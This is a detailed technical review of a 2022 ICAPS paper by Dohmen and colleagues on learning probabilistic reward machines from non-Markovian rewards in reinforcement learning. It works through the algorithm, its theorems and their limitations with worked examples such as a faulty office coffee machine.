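# Inferring Probabilistic Reward Machines from Non-Markovian Rewards: the ICAPS 2022 Paper by Ashutosh Trivedi and Coauthors

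## Rewards that depend on history and chance

*Inferring Probabilistic Reward Machines from Non-Markovian Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (Dohmen, Topper and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm that lets a learning agent infer a hidden reward rule when rewards depend on both earlier events and chance. The algorithm represents the rule as a small automaton called a probabilistic reward machine (PRM). The six authors are Taylor Dohmen and Ashutosh Trivedi of the University of Colorado Boulder, Noah Topper and George Atia of the University of Central Florida, and Andre Beckus and Alvaro Velasquez of the Air Force Research Laboratory. Their paper came out on 13 June 2022 in the proceedings of the International Conference on Automated Planning and Scheduling (ICAPS). Eleven months earlier, the same six people had released a preprint, *Learning Probabilistic Reward Machines from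 Non-Markovian Stochastic Reward Processes* (Velasquez, Beckus and colleagues, 2021), and some of the definitions changed between the two papers.

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error in an environment. At each step it is in some state s, takes an action a, moves to a new state s′ and receives a number, the reward. It seeks a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that maximizes the expected sum of future rewards, usually with a discount factor γ, so that a reward k steps away is multiplied by γ^k. The standard model, the Markov decision process, assumes that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, and that the reward depends only on the step just taken, r(s, a, s′).

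The usual algorithms rely on that assumption. Q-learning keeps a table with one entry q(s, a) for each state and action, an estimate of the return from taking a in s and acting well afterwards. After every step it moves the entry a fraction α of the way toward r + γ max q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. As Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues recall in *LTL and Beyond*, the table leads to an optimal policy if the agent visits every state-action pair infinitely often. But the agent uses the same entry for a given state and action regardless of what happened earlier.

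For a task like "fetch coffee, then deliver it to the office", one table entry for each move from each cell is not enough. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, give an example on a grid of 12 by 9 cells. The agent starts at (4, 6), steps left to the coffee machine, steps back, then goes down twice into the office at (4, 4) and earns 1. If it goes straight down twice from the start, it makes the same last move into the same cell but earns 0. The table entry for "down from (4, 5)" ends up as some mixture of the two cases. Such a reward is non-Markovian. Gaon and Brafman (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, describe a similar task in which coffee earns a reward only if somebody asked for it earlier. Depending on how often requests come and how costly coffee is to make, the agent may learn to make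 it always or never.

### Memory in the form of a machine

The remedy is to add the relevant part of the past to the state. For the coffee task, one bit recording whether the agent is carrying coffee would almost be enough. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018) proposed a general format for such memory, the reward machine, in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*.

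A reward machine takes labels as input. A designer chooses a vocabulary of high-level events and writes a labelling function that reports which of them occur at each step. In the office gridworld of Toro Icarte and colleagues, the events are coffee, mail, office, decoration and four marked places, A to D, and most steps have the empty label. Nearly all work on reward machines assumes that the labelling function is correct.

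A reward machine is a finite automaton that reads one label per step, moves to a next state and outputs a reward. The one for the coffee task has four states. It starts in u0 and moves to u1 on the label "coffee". From u1, the label "office" leads to u3 with a reward of 1. Stepping on a decoration from u0 or u1 leads to u2, where no further reward is possible. Every other move has reward 0. Because it has finitely many states, a reward machine can only distinguish histories by patterns that regular expressions can describe. It cannot keep an open-ended count of how many times a state has come up, a limit that Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) state in *Reward Machines*.

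The product of the environment and the machine treats each pair of their states ⟨s, u⟩ as a single state. When the agent takes action a in ⟨s, u⟩, it reaches ⟨s′, u′⟩ with the environment's probability p(s′ | s, a) if the machine moves from u to u′ on the label of that step, and with probability zero otherwise. The reward now depends only on the current pair and the step from it, so it is Markovian, and a policy earns the same expected return in the product as in the original task. Rens and Raskin (2020) prove this equality for their own version of the machine in *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs*.

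In the grid of Parac and colleagues, "down from (4, 5)" now has two entries. With coffee, its value is 1. Without coffee, the agent gets no reward on reaching the office and needs six more moves to fetch the coffee by the known route and return, so the value is γ^6, or about 0.53 if γ is 0.9. Ordinary Q-learning can learn both values. The agent must know the machine's state at every step, but if it has the machine, it can easily track the state by starting from u0 and applying each label as it comes.

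### Learning the machine when rewards are fixed

Toro Icarte and colleagues relied on a designer to supply the reward machine. Others soon tried to have the agent learn the machine from the rewards it receives. This differs from inverse reinforcement learning, where the learner sees behavior but not rewards.

Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019), in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, let the agent act on a provisional machine and store every episode whose rewards contradict it. A logic solver then searches for the smallest machine that reproduces all the stored episodes exactly. This search is computationally hard (the underlying decision problem is NP-complete). Even so, in a driving task where a car had to obey right-of-way rules to receive any reward, the method reached optimal policies within 100,000 training steps, while two baselines stayed near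 zero reward for up to two million.

Gaon and Brafman combined two standard reinforcement learning algorithms with two methods of learning automata. One of these was L*, Dana Angluin's 1987 method of learning an automaton by asking a teacher questions. They explicitly assume deterministic rewards. Rens, Raskin and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models*, also used L*, and further assumed that the agent already knows how the environment responds to its actions. The agent can then compute which actions are most likely to produce the sequence of events in an L* query. Whenever a reward contradicts the current machine, the agent resumes learning.

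Now suppose the coffee is sometimes weak and the office rejects it. The agent fetches and delivers coffee twice. The labels are "coffee", "office" on both trips, but the rewards are 0, 1 on the first and 0, 0 on the second. A deterministic machine always gives the same rewards for the same sequence of labels, so no deterministic machine of any size fits both trips. The exact search of Xu and colleagues starts with one state and adds states until a machine fits, so it would never stop on these data. Gaon and Brafman's scheme would have to count the same history as both rewarded and unrewarded.

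Learning can also fail by producing a machine that fits the data so far only by coincidence. If the bad delivery came after seven uneventful steps and the good one after eight, a machine can fit both by counting steps, but fitting further coincidences takes more states. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, by Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025), describes both failures, in which either no consistent machine exists or the learned one grows very large. Their own remedy keeps the machine's transitions deterministic and replaces each reward with a probability distribution. Dohmen and colleagues make the transitions probabilistic. More recently, Parac and colleagues deal with a third source of trouble, errors in the labels.

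### The probabilistic reward machine

In the 2022 paper, Dohmen and colleagues define a PRM as a tuple (AP, Γ, Y, y_I, τ, ϱ). AP is the set of events, and a label is any subset of it. Γ is a finite set of possible rewards, Y is a finite set of states, and y_I is the initial state. The function τ(y, ℓ, y′) gives the probability of moving from state y to state y′ on the label ℓ, and ϱ(y, ℓ, y′) gives the reward for that move. Lin and Zhang (2024) point out in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Probabilistic Reward Machines* that a PRM is an ordinary reward machine if every transition probability is 0 or 1. In the 2021 preprint, ϱ depended only on the current state and the label, not on the next state.

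The running example of both versions is the office task with a faulty coffee machine. One time in ten it makes weak coffee, which earns 0 on delivery instead of 1. The PRM that Dohmen and colleagues draw has five states. With descriptive names in place of their symbols, its moves are these (on any other label it stays where it is, with reward 0):

| From | Label | To | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
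| start | coffee | good coffee | 0.9 | 0 |
| start | coffee | weak coffee | 0.1 | 0 |
| good coffee | office | finished | 1 | 1 |
| weak coffee | office | finished | 1 | 0 |
| start, good coffee or weak coffee | decoration | failed | 1 | 0 |

Dohmen and colleagues use one matrix for each pair of label and reward to find the probability of a sequence of rewards. The matrix H(ℓγ) contains the probabilities of the moves on ℓ that give reward γ, and zeros elsewhere. The calculation starts with a row vector that has 1 for the initial state and 0 for every other state, multiplies it by the matrices in order, and adds up the entries of the resulting vector.

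For the labels "coffee", "office", the vector over (start, good, weak, finished, failed) begins as (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). After "coffee" with reward 0, it is (0, 0.9, 0.1, 0, 0). If the reward for "office" is 1, only the weight on good coffee is kept, and the sum is 0.9. If the reward is 0, only the weight on weak coffee is kept, and the sum is 0.1. So the reward sequence 0, 1 has probability 0.9, and 0, 0 has probability 0.1. The sequences 1, 0 and 1, 1 have probability zero because no move on "coffee" has a reward of 1.

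An agent doesn't need a PRM to act well in the office example. The expected reward for a delivery is 0.9, and a deterministic machine with a reward of exactly 0.9 at that point would lead to the same behavior. Corazza and colleagues prove more generally that two of their own machines have the same optimal policies if their expected rewards agree on every label sequence. Unlike the deterministic machine, the PRM also describes how the reward in the office comes about.

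Random moves matter more when the agent can respond to their outcome. In an example from Lin and Zhang, a warehouse robot picks up an item and delivers it. The item has a 20% chance of not being ready, and the delivery point has a 10% chance of being busy. In either case the robot has to wait, so its next action depends on whether the pickup worked.

The warehouse also reveals a restriction in the 2022 definitions. Dohmen and colleagues describe the hidden rule as a function R that assigns a probability distribution over rewards to every history of labels. They call an environment with Markovian moves and this kind of reward rule a transition-Markov decision process (TMDP). A PRM encodes R if its probability for each reward sequence equals the product of the probabilities R gives at each step. The office machine meets this condition. But the product treats each reward as independent of the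 earlier ones once the labels are fixed, and in the warehouse the rewards still depend on one another.

In the label sequence "pickup", "delivery", "delivery", each "delivery" is one attempt. The first attempt succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and after a success the second attempt earns nothing because there is no new item. The rewards 0, 1, 1 therefore have probability zero, so R must assign probability zero to a reward of 1 on the second attempt. But the rewards 0, 0, 1 occur with probability 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.072, when the delivery point is busy once and then free, so no R of the required form fits. To cover such tasks, R would have to depend on past rewards as well as past labels. The learning algorithm records both, so the limitation is in the formal definition of the problem.

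### When the agent can follow the machine

The product construction also works when the machine moves at random, with one extra factor in the transition probability. From environment state x and machine state y, action a leads to (x′, y′) with probability P(x, a, x′) · τ(y, ℓ, y′), where ℓ is the label of the step. The reward is ϱ(y, ℓ, y′). In the 2022 paper, the product's reward is defined as a function of the label alone. This must be a slip, since the reward for "office" is 1 from one state of the example and 0 from another.

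Gaon and Brafman's agent could track the automaton's state because the transitions were deterministic. When transitions are random, the labels no longer determine the machine's state. Lin and Zhang assume that the agent observes this state directly, which is reasonable for a robot that can check whether it is holding an item. An agent that sees only labels and rewards can track the state if it can infer the transitions from the rewards.

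Dohmen and colleagues call this property reward-determinism. A PRM has it if, for every state y and label ℓ, any two different next states with positive probability come with different rewards. The current state, label and reward then determine the next state.

The office PRM lacks the property because the label "coffee" can lead from the start state to either good coffee or weak coffee, with reward 0 either way. An agent that has just picked up a cup knows only that the odds are nine to one, and it learns which kind of coffee it had when it delivers the cup.

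The 2022 paper is confusing on this point, because it introduces the definition with a sentence that describes a different property, that "every state and label uniquely determines the reward". The office machine has that property but fails the formal condition. A machine that satisfied both would have only one possible next state for each state and label, so it would not be random. For the same reason, no PRM with a random move could be reward-deterministic under the 2021 preprint's definition, where state and label alone set the reward. Such a PRM can be reward-deterministic only under the later definition, which attaches the reward to the whole transition.

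A reward-deterministic machine can represent the office task. It has one state for "carrying coffee" and makes the random draw only at delivery, with one end state for a reward of 1 and another for a reward of 0. The algorithm learned a machine of this kind.

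## How the algorithm infers the machine

The algorithm adapts L\*, Angluin's method of learning by asking questions, to an agent that can only act and collect rewards. Dohmen and colleagues built it from two earlier adaptations. *L\*-Based Learning of Markov Decision Processes (Extended Version)* (Tappler, Aichernig and colleagues, 2019) extended L\* to systems that respond at random. *Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2020) showed how an agent can answer the questions through reinforcement learning if rewards are deterministic.

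### L* and its teacher

L* learns a finite automaton that accepts some words and rejects all others. The learner knows the alphabet and has access to a teacher, which is anything that can answer two kinds of question. In a membership query, the learner asks whether the automaton accepts a particular word. In an equivalence query, the learner presents a complete hypothesis, and the teacher either confirms it or returns a counterexample, a word that the hypothesis wrongly accepts or rejects.

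The learner records the answers in a table. Each row stands for the beginning of a word (from the set S), each column stands for an ending (from the set E), and each cell holds the answer for the two joined together. Beginnings with different rows must lead to different states, because the answers differ for at least one ending. For example, if the coffee machine in the office task is reliable and the automaton accepts a word if its last step earns a reward, then it accepts "coffee" followed by "office" but not "office" alone. The beginning "coffee" and the empty beginning therefore lead to different states, so the automaton has at least two.

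The table must be closed and consistent before the learner can build a hypothesis from it. It is closed if adding one letter to any beginning in S gives a row that some beginning in S already has. Otherwise some transition would lead to a state that doesn't exist, so the learner adds the missing row. The table is consistent if any two beginnings in S with equal rows still have equal rows after the same letter is added to both. Otherwise one state would have two different successors on that letter, so the learner adds a column that separates the two beginnings. Every counterexample leads to at least one new state, so L* needs at most n − 1 counterexamples for a target with n states.

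### What changes for an agent

To find out what a word earns, an agent has to find actions that make the word's events happen in order, such as "red, blue, red" in an example from Velasquez and colleagues. Equivalence queries are also a problem, because nobody knows the true machine and can confirm that a hypothesis matches it.

Xu and colleagues give the agent temporary rewards for producing the sequence in a membership query. If it hasn't succeeded after a set number of episodes (500 in their experiments), the answer is a provisional "no", which changes to "yes" if the agent later produces the sequence. In place of an equivalence query, the agent acts on the hypothesis until a reward contradicts it.

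Each membership query checks whether a sequence of labels and rewards is possible, for example "coffee" with reward 0 and then "office" with reward 1. A single delivery with reward 0 rules out that sequence if rewards are deterministic, but it proves very little if the coffee machine is faulty.

Tappler and colleagues replace the yes-or-no answers with counts. Their example is a faulty coffee machine, which responds to a coin and a button press with coffee 80% of the time and otherwise resets itself. Tappler and colleagues can feed the system any input, so they don't have the agent's difficulty with membership queries. Dohmen and colleagues treat labels as the inputs and rewards as the outputs. They keep the counts of Tappler and colleagues and collect them the way Xu and colleagues proposed.

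### Counting rewards and comparing histories

In the 2022 algorithm, each row of the observation table is a history of labels and rewards, such as "coffee 0, office 1". Each column is an experiment, a continuation that ends in a label, such as "office" or "coffee 0, office". Each cell records how often each reward followed the row's history and the column's experiment.

The rows of the 2021 preprint contained only labels. In Lin and Zhang's warehouse task, a second delivery attempt is rewarded about 7% of the time overall, but never after a rewarded first attempt and about 26% of the time after an unrewarded one. Rows must include rewards to capture this difference, so the preprint's rows lose it.

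Two histories should lead to the same state if the same reward probabilities follow them. Observed frequencies vary by chance, though, so the algorithm needs a margin of error. It treats two cells as different if, for some reward, their frequencies differ by more than

√(½ ln(2/C)) × (√(1/N) + √(1/N′)).

N and N′ are the numbers of samples in the two cells. C is a small number, and Dohmen and colleagues recommend 1/M³, where M is the number of samples taken so far. The formula is based on Hoeffding's inequality, under which a frequency computed from N samples has at least a 1 − C chance of lying within √(ln(2/C)/(2N)) of the true probability. This distance is the cell's margin, and the threshold is the sum of the two cells' margins. If the gap between the frequencies exceeds the threshold, either the true probabilities differ or at least one frequency lies outside its margin.

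The cube comes from the convergence proof of Tappler and colleagues. The number of comparisons grows at most in proportion to the number of samples n, so the chance of a false result at that stage is at most proportional to n × C. If C is 1/n^r with r greater than 2, the sum of these chances over all n is finite, so false results almost surely stop at some point.

Because of this caution, the algorithm needs many samples to tell two cells apart. With M = 1,000, the first factor of the threshold is about 3.27. If each cell has 100 samples, the gap must exceed about 0.65. If each has 40, the gap must exceed 1, which is impossible, so the algorithm cannot distinguish any two such cells. Distinguishing a probability of 0.9 from 1.0 takes roughly 5,800 samples in each cell, by which time M is about 12,000. If the office had a second coffee machine that never failed and had its own label, the algorithm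 could treat coffee from either machine as the same state until it had recorded thousands of deliveries of each.

In their experiments, Tappler and colleagues fixed the error parameter at 0.05 because this worked better than letting it shrink, although the proof no longer applies when the parameter is fixed. At 0.05, 100 samples in each cell are enough to detect a gap of 0.28, and about 740 in each are enough to distinguish 0.9 from 1.0.

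The definition of the test in the 2022 paper contains a misprint. As printed, two histories count as different if "either" both have data "or" some reward's frequencies differ by more than the threshold. Any two histories with data would then count as different, even if their frequencies were identical. The preprint and the original definition by Tappler and colleagues both use "and" instead of "or". The discussion of experiments in the 2022 paper also describes a test that needs data for both histories. A history without data is therefore compatible with every other history.

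Tappler and colleagues used a shortcut that both versions of the PRM paper leave out. Once two histories had enough data, their algorithm separated them if any output had been seen after only one of them. This is quick when an outcome is impossible after one history and common after the other, but it can mislead when an outcome is merely rare.

### Grouping histories and repairing the table

Two rows are compatible if the test finds no difference in any column. Ordinary L* can sort rows into separate groups because it groups equal rows, but compatible rows may not always separate this way. Suppose three histories have 100 samples each, and a reward of 1 follows them with frequencies 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. If the test counts only frequency gaps above 0.65 as differences, the second history is compatible with the first and the third, but the first and third are not compatible with each other.

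The algorithm settles such cases by comparing how much data each history has. A history's rank is the number of next steps recorded after it, and its representative is the compatible history with the highest rank. The representatives become the states of the machine. In the example, the middle history joins whichever of the outer two has the higher rank, provided that rank is also higher than the middle history's.

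Closedness and consistency now refer to compatible rows. If two compatible histories become incompatible after the same label and reward, the algorithm adds a new column for the experiment that revealed the difference. If an observed one-step extension is compatible with no representative, it becomes a new row. The test merges histories by default, so the machine tends to start small and gain states as the algorithm finds evidence that histories differ.

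### Collecting the data

New rows and columns create cells that need data, and the algorithm issues a membership query for each. The query sets up a temporary reward machine with one state for each stage of the wanted sequence. If the sequence is "coffee, office", the agent gets a reward of 1 for "coffee" and another 1 for "office" after that. Q-learning uses these artificial rewards, while the table records the real ones. Every episode adds to the counts for all the histories it passes through, whether or not it produces the wanted sequence.

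On any other label, the temporary machine stays in the same state and gives no reward. An agent that gets coffee, steps on a decoration and then enters the office still receives the full 2, although it has produced no data on "coffee, office". Discounting favors avoiding the detour, since later rewards count for less, but it doesn't always prevent one. Suppose that after getting coffee, the agent can either try a move that reaches the office immediately half the time and otherwise never, or take a route that always gets there one step later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the second option is worth 0.9 and the first only 0.5. The agent learns to take the second, which never yields the exact sequence. Dohmen and colleagues state that the agent converges to a policy that produces the query "with optimal probability", but these rewards don't guarantee that when movement is random.

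The temporary machine must also ignore the rewards in the query, since the agent cannot make a delivery fail. Only about one delivery in ten provides relevant data for a query about what follows "coffee 0, office 0".

The number of queries grows quickly. With four labels, two possible rewards and four experiments, one new history can lead to 36 queries, four for the history itself and four for each of its eight one-step extensions. Each query starts with a new Q-table and runs for a fixed number of episodes. The preprint's version could stop a query early once it had enough samples.

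### Building and testing a hypothesis

Once the table is closed and consistent, the algorithm builds a PRM. Each state pairs a representative history with the last reward. From a state with representative r, the label ℓ and reward γ lead to the state that pairs the representative of the history rℓγ with γ. The transition's probability is the share of γ among the rewards recorded after r and ℓ. The algorithm does not pool the representative's counts with those of other histories in the group.

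The inferred machine is always reward-deterministic. Because the last reward is part of the state, a delivery that earns a reward and one that is rejected lead to separate states, even if the difference has no effect on what happens later.

If the algorithm has fewer samples for a state and label than a preset minimum, it makes that label lead from that state to a sink state, which the machine never leaves and where every reward is 0.

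To answer the equivalence query, the agent trains on the real task, using the hypothesis as its memory and learning from the real rewards. A counterexample is a string of labels and rewards that is impossible under the hypothesis or leads to the sink. When the agent finds one, the algorithm adds the string and all its prefixes to the table and starts another round. It stops after a preset number of episodes without a counterexample.

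An earlier passage of the 2022 paper describes counterexamples differently, as label sequences that are new or that earn different rewards than before. Under this rule, which the preprint used, even the correct machine for the office task would keep failing, because only some deliveries earn a reward.

Wrong probabilities alone never produce a counterexample. If 20 of the first 100 deliveries happen to fail, the hypothesis contains a success probability of 0.8 instead of the true 0.9, but both outcomes remain possible. The estimate improves only as more episodes add to the counts.

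A missing state is more serious. Suppose a second coffee machine fails 40% of the time and the algorithm has grouped its coffee with the first machine's. Either reward is possible after either machine, so no single delivery contradicts the hypothesis. With M = 10,000, the test would need about 630 deliveries from each machine to distinguish them, and the algorithm may stop before it has that many.

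Tappler and colleagues guard against this with a second check in their equivalence query. They compare the frequencies after each well-sampled history with those of its representative, and treat a statistical difference as a counterexample. Learning can continue even after a search finds no counterexample. In their gridworld tests, it ran for at least 500 rounds, then stopped once the sink was unreachable and at least 99% of histories were compatible with exactly one representative, or when it reached a maximum number of rounds.

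On the first gridworld, this took 1,147 rounds and about 390,000 runs, and the learned model had the correct number of states, 35. IoAlergia, which learns from a fixed set of data, found 21 states with about the same amount of data. On a 272-state model of a coin-flipping protocol, Tappler and colleagues recovered only 163 states, because short runs rarely reach many of the others.

### The office task through one round

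The office task shows how these steps work together. To keep the strings short, suppose any of four labels (coffee, office, decoration or empty) can come next at any time. This was true of some of Dohmen and colleagues' test environments, where labels depended on the agent's actions.

The 2022 paper says only that the table starts empty. Without experiments, the algorithm could not distinguish any two histories, so this example follows Tappler and colleagues and starts with each single label as an experiment. The only row at first is the empty history. With no data yet, the first hypothesis sends every label to the sink, so the first episode must be a counterexample. Suppose it begins with "coffee 0, office 1" and continues with empty steps. All its prefixes become rows, and membership queries fill in their cells.

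After enough episodes, the main rows look like this. Each cell gives the approximate share of cases in which the reward was 1.

| History | coffee | office | decoration | empty | coffee 0, office |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing yet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| coffee 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| coffee 0, office 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At first the table lacks the last column. The test distinguishes "coffee 0" from the other two rows by the result of "office", which takes about 70 samples on each side of the comparison if M is 10,000. The empty history and the completed delivery still look identical because no single label yields a reward after either.

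But the table is inconsistent. If "coffee 0" follows each of these two histories, "office" then earns a reward 90% of the time after one and never after the other. The algorithm adds "coffee 0, office" as an experiment, so their rows now differ.

The table is now closed as well. A history in which the agent has stepped on a decoration or had a delivery rejected is compatible with the completed delivery, because none of these can lead to any further reward. There are three representatives, and pairing them with the last reward gives four reachable states: start, carrying coffee, ended with reward 1, and ended with reward 0.

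Dohmen and colleagues report a machine with these states, in which a delivery earns a reward with probability 0.91 and fails with probability 0.09, close to the true 0.9 and 0.1. If every state and label has enough data, the next equivalence query finds no counterexample and the algorithm stops.

Inference is harder on a real grid. In the layout of Parac and colleagues, the agent needs two uneventful steps between the coffee machine and the last move into the office, so "coffee" is never directly followed by "office". The table cell for that sequence stays empty and can't help tell states apart. To recognize that the agent has coffee, the algorithm needs the longer experiment "empty 0, empty 0, office", which it builds one step at a time, with a new set of membership queries for each column it adds.

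## What the theorems and experiments establish

Dohmen and colleagues briefly report some experiments and state three theorems about the product of environment and machine, the convergence of the learned machine, and the size of PRMs compared with deterministic machines. Small examples show that all three theorems cover less than their wording suggests.

### Theorem 1: the product

By Theorem 1, if a PRM H encodes the reward function of an environment M, then M and the product M × H have the same probability of producing a given sequence of labels with a given reward at the end, for any fixed sequence of actions.

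A short calculation confirms this. Labels depend only on how the environment moves, which is the same in both. For the reward, the calculation sums the machine's probability for each full reward sequence over all possible earlier rewards. Because H encodes the reward function, the probabilities at every earlier step sum to 1, leaving the correct probability for the last reward. The printed proof assumes partway through that H is reward-deterministic, but this calculation works for any PRM.

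But agents react to what they observe instead of following a fixed list of actions. Suppose the office task also has a canteen that accepts any coffee for a reward of 0.5, and only the first delivery counts. In the product with the five-state office PRM, the state shows whether the coffee is good or weak, so the best policy takes good coffee to the office and weak coffee to the canteen. It earns 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95 on average. In the real task the agent can't tell good coffee from weak, so it can't follow this policy, even though Theorem 1 holds. The best it can do is always go to the office, which earns 0.9 on average. Reward-deterministic machines, the only kind the algorithm produces, avoid this problem because the agent can work out their state from labels and rewards.

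The requirement that H encode the reward function also excludes some simple tasks, such as Lin and Zhang's warehouse. It also excludes a coffee machine that either works or stays broken for a whole episode, with equal chances. If the agent makes two deliveries, the rewards are 1, 1 or 0, 0. Each delivery succeeds half the time, so treating them as independent would give the sequence 1, 0 a probability of 1/4, although it never happens. A PRM can describe the task with one random move, at the first delivery, to a "working" or a "broken" state. This PRM is reward-deterministic, so the algorithm could learn it, but the theorems don't cover it. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (2024) uses a weaker condition that allows such tasks. It requires the reward to be independent of the past only once the machine's current state and label are fixed.

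### Theorem 2: convergence

Theorem 2 applies when a PRM with k states encodes the reward function and episodes last at least k² + 1 steps. If the environment can produce every sequence of labels, the learned machine almost surely converges to the true one as the number of equivalence queries goes to infinity. Otherwise, it converges only on the label sequences that the environment can produce.

Dohmen and colleagues take their convergence argument from Tappler and colleagues, whose algorithm converges if it tests the system at random. To imitate random testing, Dohmen and colleagues start each query with a learning rate near zero and raise it later, so that the agent at first acts almost at random. The usual convergence results for Q-learning don't apply to this schedule, because they require a learning rate that shrinks over time.

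The theorem gives no rate of convergence, so a user cannot work out from it how many episodes are enough. It also assumes an endless series of equivalence queries, but the algorithm stops at the first one that finds no counterexample. A run can therefore end with a state missing, as in the earlier example of two coffee machines with different failure rates.

The required episode length is too short for many environments. It comes from a lemma that two models with at most n states are equivalent if they agree on all sequences of up to n² + 1 steps. Theorem 2 counts only the states of the reward machine. That count is enough if any label can come next at any time, but on a grid the agent also needs time to walk. The smaller office machine has four states, so the theorem requires episodes of 17 steps. If the office is 20 steps away, no episode includes a delivery, and the algorithm cannot learn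 that deliveries earn rewards.

Counting the states of the product instead would fix this, at least in theory. On a 12-by-9 grid, the product with a four-state machine has 432 states, so the lemma's bound becomes 186,625 steps. Much shorter episodes would normally be enough, provided they are long enough for the agent to finish the task.

Theorem 2 also allows the true machine to be any finite PRM, although the algorithm can only learn reward-deterministic ones. Suppose each visit to a pump has a 1/2 chance of filling a tank, and the agent can't see whether it worked. A delivery ends the task, and earns a reward of 1 if the tank is full. A PRM needs only three states to model this: empty, full and finished.

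After n visits, the tank is full with probability 1 − 2^(−n), so the chance of a successful delivery is 0.5 after one visit, 0.75 after two, and 0.875 after three. Every visit gives reward 0, so a reward-deterministic machine has exactly one possible state after each number of visits. Each of these states must have a different success probability, so no finite reward-deterministic machine can represent this task.

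For a three-state PRM, the theorem requires episodes of ten steps. With episodes that long, the algorithm could learn the right probabilities for up to nine visits, but the machine it learned would have to be wrong for some larger number of visits. Even within ten steps, distinguishing four visits from five with the recommended error parameter takes about 75,000 deliveries after four visits and another 75,000 after five.

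Tappler and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that the system has a finite deterministic model. They prove that such a model exists only if all histories can be sorted into finitely many groups whose members share the same last output and future behavior, and the pump's histories can't be sorted this way.

### Theorem 3: size

According to Theorem 3, the chance events in a reward-deterministic PRM can be moved into the environment. If the environment has m states and the PRM has n, there is a larger environment with mn states and a deterministic reward machine with O(2^n) states whose product is equivalent to the product of the original two.

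Dohmen and colleagues write in their introduction that "an exponential blowup in size is required" to do without PRMs. But O(2^n) is only an upper bound. To show that the blowup is required, they would have to give tasks for which every suitable deterministic machine is exponentially large, and the paper doesn't include any.

The theorem also fails on the office task. The larger environment keeps the original labels, and a deterministic machine always gives the same rewards for the labels "coffee", "office", but in the task the final reward can be either 1 or 0. In the proof, each state of the deterministic machine is a set of pairs of a PRM state and the last reward. After "coffee", "office", this set contains a pair with reward 1 and a pair with reward 0. The proof defines the machine's output only for sets in which all the rewards agree, so the machine has no output here.

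Labels that revealed the outcome would solve this, but they would also remove the exponential blowup. The larger environment already tracks the PRM's state. If each label also included the next PRM state, a deterministic machine with n states could follow it and give the right rewards, and a single state would be enough if each label included the reward.

The pump is a better example of how compact PRMs can be, since its PRM has three states and an equivalent reward-deterministic machine would need infinitely many. But the algorithm cannot learn that three-state PRM.

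### The 2022 experiments

Dohmen and colleagues write that "the key contribution of this paper is theoretical". They implemented the algorithm in Python and tried it on small environments and reward machines.

For the office task, the algorithm learned the four-state machine described earlier instead of the original five-state PRM. The learned probability of a successful delivery is 0.91, which is 0.01 too high, an error typical of a sample of about 900 deliveries. Four states is the minimum under the paper's definition because each transition has a single reward, so the two outcomes of a delivery need separate end states.

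In Dohmen and colleagues' drawing, the learned machine has no transition for "office" from the start state. The original PRM stays in the start state and gives no reward if the agent enters the office without coffee. The two machines are therefore equivalent only if the agent cannot reach the office before getting coffee, or if the drawing leaves out a transition.

In other small tests, the algorithm "consistently" learned PRMs in less than a minute on an ordinary laptop. Its running time grew exponentially with the number of states in the true machine, but linearly with the number of transitions.

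The size of the environment made little difference when labels described the agent's actions, because every label was available everywhere. When labels described places, a larger environment could make some of them very rare, and the algorithm then struggled to learn correct machines. Dohmen and colleagues attribute this to the statistical test, which does not distinguish impossible histories from ones that haven't come up yet. They suggest adding an oracle that identifies the label sequences the environment can produce.

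These results are hard to assess. Dohmen and colleagues don't report how many environments they tried, how large these were, how many times they ran each test or how many samples the algorithm used. They don't compare it with other methods, and they give no success rates or running times beyond the one-minute figure. They also don't measure how much reward the agent earned, although the 2021 preprint included a policy experiment. They say further research must assess how practical the approach is.

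### Random rewards with fixed transitions

Corazza and colleagues tested their alternative, the stochastic reward machine, more thoroughly. They presented it at AAAI in 2022 and released an extended version in October 2025. In these machines only the rewards are random and can take any value in an interval, whereas a PRM has a finite set of possible rewards.

The learner requires a noise bound ε in advance, equal to half the width of the widest reward interval. A machine fits an episode if every reward lies within ε of the machine's predicted mean. When an episode doesn't fit, the learner first tries to adjust the predicted means. If that fails, a constraint solver searches for the smallest machine that fits all the stored counterexamples, starting with one state. The learner then re-estimates the means from all the episodes so far.

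In the Mining case study, an agent must find equipment, then gold or platinum, and take the ore to a market where prices vary. In Harvest, it must plant, water, harvest and sell in that order, and the reward depends on the condition of the crop. Corazza and colleagues compared their method with the exact search of Xu and colleagues, which assumes deterministic rewards, and with a baseline that replays each counterexample several times and averages the rewards. They ran each method ten times.

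In Mining, the paper's method reached an optimal policy sooner than the baseline, which used 20 replays per counterexample. In Harvest, it also learned an optimal policy, while the baseline got stuck trying to collect just five samples of a sequence, because the same sequence rarely occurs twice. The exact search timed out in both tasks as it tried increasingly large machines. Without noise, all three methods did equally well. The paper's method clearly outperformed a deep Q-network that received the last 200 labels as input.

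The office task, however, is outside the scope of Corazza and colleagues' convergence theorem. Its rewards range from 0 to 1, so ε is 0.5. A machine with one state and a predicted mean of 0.5 then fits every episode, and the learner never finds a counterexample. The theorem excludes such cases by assuming that two reward distributions have the same mean if one interval of width 2ε can cover both. In the office task, the distributions for a successful step and an uneventful one violate this assumption because they fit in one such interval but have different means.

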